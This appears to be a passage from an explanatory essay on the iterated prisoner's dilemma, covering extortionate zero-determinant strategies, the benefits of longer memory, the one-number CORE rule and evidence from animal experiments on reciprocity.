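In 1992 the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson applied this idea to evolution. One rule that survives in their model defects in the first round of every partnership, so its defecting state is always used. It switches to cooperation if its partner also defected, and from then on plays win-stay, lose-shift. The opening defection works like a handshake. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, two such players earn 18 each, 2 less than two tit-for-tat players. Against this rule, an unconditional cooperator loses 10 and an unconditional defector earns 14.2, so neither of these one-state rules can invade.

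Occasional defectors can also preserve tit-for-tat's ability to retaliate. Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses 1 over a whole partnership and an unconditional cooperator loses 10. If a share d of partners are defectors, the ability to retaliate saves a player 9d on average, so it is worth keeping if it reduces the player's payoff by less than that. If it takes 0.1% of the 20 that cooperators usually earn, about one defector in every 450 partners is enough to preserve it.

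*V. cholerae* grows about 0.025% more slowly when it builds its T6SS all the time. If the ability to retaliate reduced payoffs by the same proportion, one defector in 1,800 partners would be enough to preserve it. But nobody has measured how much remembering partners' moves reduces an animal's fitness, and an animal may use the same memory to find food or avoid predators. A small disadvantage can explain why organisms lose an ability they never use, but it explains less well why animals that already have good memories lack complex rules.

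### Strategies that extort

A rule can also fail in evolution even though it beats every partner it meets. The clearest examples are the zero-determinant strategies described in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012). These strategies remember only the last round, but with carefully chosen response probabilities they can force a fixed relation between the two players' scores, whatever the partner does.

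Press and Dyson give an example with Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). The extorting player, X, cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | X cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the partner defected | 1/2 |
| Only X defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

To see how this works, consider how often X changes its move. Over a very long match, X must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back. Let A be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, B the share in which only the partner defects, and D the share in which only X defects. X stops cooperating after 2/13 of the rounds in A and half of those in B. It starts again after 7/26 of the rounds in D, and never after both have defected. The two must balance:

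(2/13)A + (1/2)B = (7/26)D, or 4A + 13B = 7D.

With these payoffs, that is the same as

X's score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1).

X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is therefore always three times its partner's. If the partner always cooperates, B is zero, A is 7/11 and D is 4/11. X then averages 3.73 a round and the partner 1.91. The partner would get only 1 by always defecting, so it does best to cooperate even though the result is unfair. Tit-for-tat is the fair version of this kind of strategy, with a factor of one instead of three.

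Press and Dyson simulated partners that changed their behaviour in small steps to raise their own scores. In every run, these changes gave the extortioner the highest possible score. But the extortioner's strategy was fixed, and only one pair was playing. In an evolving population, successful extortioners soon meet other extortioners. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so once two of them have both defected, they keep defecting and earn 1 point each per round.

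Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, studied a related strategy that fixes its partner's score at 2. The table shows its average payoffs and those of win-stay, lose-shift:

| | Partner fixes scores | Partner plays win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixes scores** | 2 | 2.45 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 2 | 3 |

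The score-fixing strategy outscores win-stay, lose-shift when the two meet. But both strategies score 2 against score-fixing partners, and win-stay, lose-shift scores more against partners that play win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore has the higher average in any mixture of the two, and it eventually replaces the score-fixing strategy.

Adami and Hintze then let strategies mutate. They started 40 populations of 1,024 players with the score-fixing strategy. On average, the populations evolved towards a generous cooperator, even though the score-fixing strategy had a slight advantage over that cooperator without mutation. Most mutants of the score-fixing strategy no longer had the exact probabilities needed to fix a partner's score, and the strategy itself generally did badly against other strategies that defected.

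Recognising their own kind can change the outcome for score-fixing players. If they cooperate with each other, they can displace always-defect once they make up more than 20% of the population. The required share rises to 69% if their opponents also cooperate among themselves and defect against the score-fixers. Adami and Hintze expect an arms race between recognising partners and imitating them.

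### Where longer memory helps

Press and Dyson also proved that a player gains nothing from a longer memory against a fixed opponent with a shorter one, because the opponent cannot respond to events it has forgotten. For any long-memory strategy, some short-memory strategy gives both players the same average scores against that opponent. Researchers sometimes cite this result as a reason to study only memory-1 rules, but it applies to one match against a fixed opponent. Adami and Hintze point out that a longer memory could still help a strategy recognise its own kind, and so do better in a population.

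It can also make cooperation more stable. Consider the all-or-none rule with a memory of k rounds. A partner that defects once saves c, but both players then defect for k rounds and lose b − c in each. In a match with no foreseeable end, defection does not pay if

k(b − c) ≥ c, or b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

With a memory of one round, the rule is the same as win-stay, lose-shift, and b must be at least twice c. With two rounds, b needs to be only 1.5 times c, and with three, 1.33 times. But players with longer memories take longer to recover from a mistake.

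Hilbe and colleagues tested whether such rules could evolve. They started with 100 players that always defected and introduced ten million mutants, one at a time, each with random chances of cooperating after each history. Among memory-2 players, cooperation increased sharply once b was more than 1.5 times c. Memory-1 players cooperated much of the time only when b was more than twice c. The most successful memory-2 rules used both rounds, although memory-2 players could also have used win-stay, lose-shift, which needs only one. If b is large enough, remembering more than one round adds little.

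Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, found a similar benefit for rules that respond only to the partner's moves. Longer memory led to more cooperation, but the increase was much smaller if players remembered only how often their partner had cooperated, and not in which rounds. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from remembering the order of events, which an animal's general impression of a partner might not preserve.

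Glynatsi and colleagues worked out how forgiving a player can be if it counts its partner's defections over the last n rounds. If cooperating gives the partner b and takes c from the player, each defection must lower the player's chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb). The partner then gains nothing by defecting, even if it has a longer memory. With b = 3, c = 1 and a memory of two rounds, the player can cooperate up to 83% of the time after one defection and 67% after two.

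Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, extended the comparison to players on a network. In one example, their formulas give the following thresholds for cooperation to become more common than defection:

| Type of encounter or rule | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| Players meet once | 10 |
| Rules use the partner's last move | 3.4 |
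| Rules use both players' last moves | 1.9 |

These figures are for endless matches without mistakes, where payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. Longer memories lowered the thresholds further. But when partnerships were likely to be short, longer memory lost its advantage because players had little history to use. Even a very low error rate removed the benefit of deterministic rules that used only the partner's last move.

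The type of game matters too. In a snowdrift game, each player does best by making the opposite move to its partner, and in many such games a pair earns most by taking turns. Nowak found that memory-1 players usually failed to reach the highest payoff, while memory-2 players reached it in large populations with fairly high mutation rates. In the prisoner's dilemma, memory-1 was enough. Animals that take turns might therefore benefit more from remembering a second round than animals in a prisoner's dilemma.

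### A long history in one number

Rules can use a long history without storing it all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, propose one called CORE. It keeps a single number, which starts at zero and cannot rise above a chosen threshold. The player follows these steps:

1. Cooperate if the number is at the threshold, and defect otherwise.
2. If both players made the same move, add one, unless the number is already at the threshold.
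3. If they made different moves, subtract one, or reset the number to zero if it was at the threshold.

With a threshold of three, two CORE players defect for the first three rounds and then cooperate. If one defects by mistake, both numbers return to zero, and cooperation resumes three rounds later. Each player never needs to remember the order of past moves, but its number depends on everything that has happened since the last reset.

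CORE needs only four internal states at this threshold, whereas a full memory-3 rule needs 64 responses. The rapid growth in the number of possible rules therefore matters less, because an organism that can summarise many histories in the same way does not need a separate instruction for each one. A protein or hormone whose level rose and fell with experience might serve as such a summary, although no known organism uses CORE.

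Against a partner that uses CORE, no other strategy earns more than CORE if the threshold is at least c/(b − c). If b is 1.2 times c, for example, the threshold must be at least five. In populations simulated by Zhang and colleagues, CORE had the advantage over tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and an extortioner. Always-defect had the advantage over CORE when CORE's threshold was three, but CORE had the advantage at higher thresholds. Two CORE players could still cooperate well if their thresholds differed, whereas all-or-none players with different memory lengths often could not, so a mutation in memory length could disrupt their cooperation.

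CORE did slightly worse than CURE, another rule that keeps one number. CURE stops cooperating when its partner has defected too many more times than it has. But unconditional cooperators can build up in a CURE population, and CORE can then take over.

These results come from infinitely long matches. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, two CORE players with a threshold of three would defect for the first three rounds and so earn only 14.6 each, compared with 20 each for two tit-for-tat players. CORE is therefore more promising for long partnerships than short ones.

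### Strategies bred by computer

Recent computer tournaments suggest that complex rules can win. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used algorithms to improve strategies against more than 170 opponents, including many classic ones. All the resulting strategies won standard tournaments against those opponents, and they were also among the best when players sometimes made mistakes.

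The researchers had trained these strategies against the same opponents they faced in the tournaments, an advantage that an animal meeting an unfamiliar population would not have. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) examined 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found that none did well across all of them. So a complex strategy's success in some tournaments does not make it the best in general, and the same is true of tit-for-tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments.

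A high tournament score also does not guarantee that a strategy can spread. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues tested this with 164 strategies that competed in simulated populations with births and deaths. Strategies with long memories and sophisticated behaviour outperformed many that do well in two-player matches. Some trained strategies evolved a handshake, a series of opening moves that identifies players using the same strategy, and the strategies that best resisted invasion used one.

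Other searches have found successful rules with only slightly more memory than tit-for-tat. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a memory-2 rule that beat a wide range of strategies and became dominant in varied populations. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search for memory-3 rules that cooperate with their own kind and never let a partner outscore them. Only a tiny fraction qualified, and one of these, CAPRI, overwhelmed other strategies in simulated evolution under many conditions.

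Together, these studies are good evidence that complex rules can win, both in tournaments and in evolving populations. Most of them assume that memory and computation use no resources, so they do not show that such rules would win in every real species.

### Can evolution find them?

A computer search can find a rule that natural selection would be unlikely to reach. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence that having more possible rules can be a disadvantage. They paired players that could use both players' last moves with players that could use only their partner's last move. Each player repeatedly tried a random new strategy and tended to keep it if it improved the player's payoff.

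With b at 1 and c at 0.5, the simpler players averaged 0.142 a round against the more complex ones, who averaged 0.091. Two complex players playing each other earned 0.135 each, more than the 0.114 that two simple players earned. But a simple player could earn even more by joining a population of complex ones. Selection could therefore favour a smaller set of strategies even though everyone would end up worse off. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma.

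This was mostly because of how players found new strategies. A complex player drew four random probabilities, which usually gave it a middling rate of cooperation. A simple player drew only two, so it was more likely to find an extreme strategy, such as nearly always defecting. When the team drew four probabilities for every player and averaged them to make the simpler strategies, the complex players won. With strong selection and a low ratio of c to b, they could also win without this change.

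Schmid and colleagues give a plausible reason why complex rules might be hard for evolution to find, but it depends on the assumption that a mutation replaces the whole strategy with random numbers. A genetic mutation usually alters an existing response and leaves the others alone.

Nowak found the opposite pattern when each response was almost fully cooperative or almost fully defecting. In populations of 1,000 with a 1% mutation rate, players that could use any of the 65,536 memory-2 rules reached the highest payoff in every game he tested, while players limited to the 16 memory-1 rules reached it in only some. The larger set was harder to search, but it contained more ways to succeed, and this outweighed the difficulty. Here too, however, mutation replaced whole strategies.

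Glynatsi and colleagues give another reason why larger sets need not be harder to search. They compared rules that can sustain full cooperation with rules that keep a pair in stable defection. When c is small enough relative to b, the cooperative rules take up more of the strategy space, and their advantage grows with memory length. A random mutation is then more likely to land near a cooperative rule than a defecting one.

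Evolution has produced at least one demanding rule, so the claim that it cannot find complex rules is too strong. *P. aeruginosa* aims its retaliation and often repeats it, although this requires no long record of past encounters. It is still unknown how easily evolution could produce a longer memory for partners' moves, because nobody has traced the mutations involved in any species.

### What experiments could have missed

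Many experiments compare a partner that always helps with one that never does. Such experiments can show that an animal responds to its partner, but not how many past rounds it takes into account. The table compares tit-for-tat with two memory-2 rules. Tit-for-two-tats refuses only after two refusals in a row, and two-tits-for-tat refuses if the partner refused in either of the last two rounds.

| Partner's last two moves | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Two-tits-for-tat |
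|---|---|---|---|
| Helped, then helped | Help | Help | Help |
| Refused, then refused | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refused, then helped | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Helped, then refused | Refuse | Help | Refuse |

A partner that never changes its behaviour produces only the cases in the first two rows, where all three rules give the same response. To tell the rules apart, researchers have to make the same partner help on one occasion and refuse on another, as Schweinfurth and Taborsky did with Norway rats. The rats' preference for partners that had helped most recently fits tit-for-tat better than either memory-2 rule. This is evidence for a simple rule, but only in one species and one kind of task.

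Measuring a complete memory-2 rule would take much longer because it has 16 responses. Observing each response 20 times would require at least 320 rounds. This might be feasible with bacteria or captive rats. Among superb starlings, which return help after an average of 272 days, 320 rounds could take more than two centuries. Researchers could combine observations from many birds, but they would have to assume that all the birds followed the same rule.

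A good test of memory length could still miss other kinds of complexity. Pied flycatchers distinguish a neighbour that refused to help from one that was absent, and legumes compare nodules across their whole root system. Neither ability requires remembering more rounds, but tit-for-tat includes neither. The lack of known memory-2 or memory-3 rules in nature is therefore only weak evidence that organisms respond to partners in simple ways. It is not evidence that longer rules are common either, and the one experiment that could have revealed such a rule in rats suggested that they respond to the last encounter instead.
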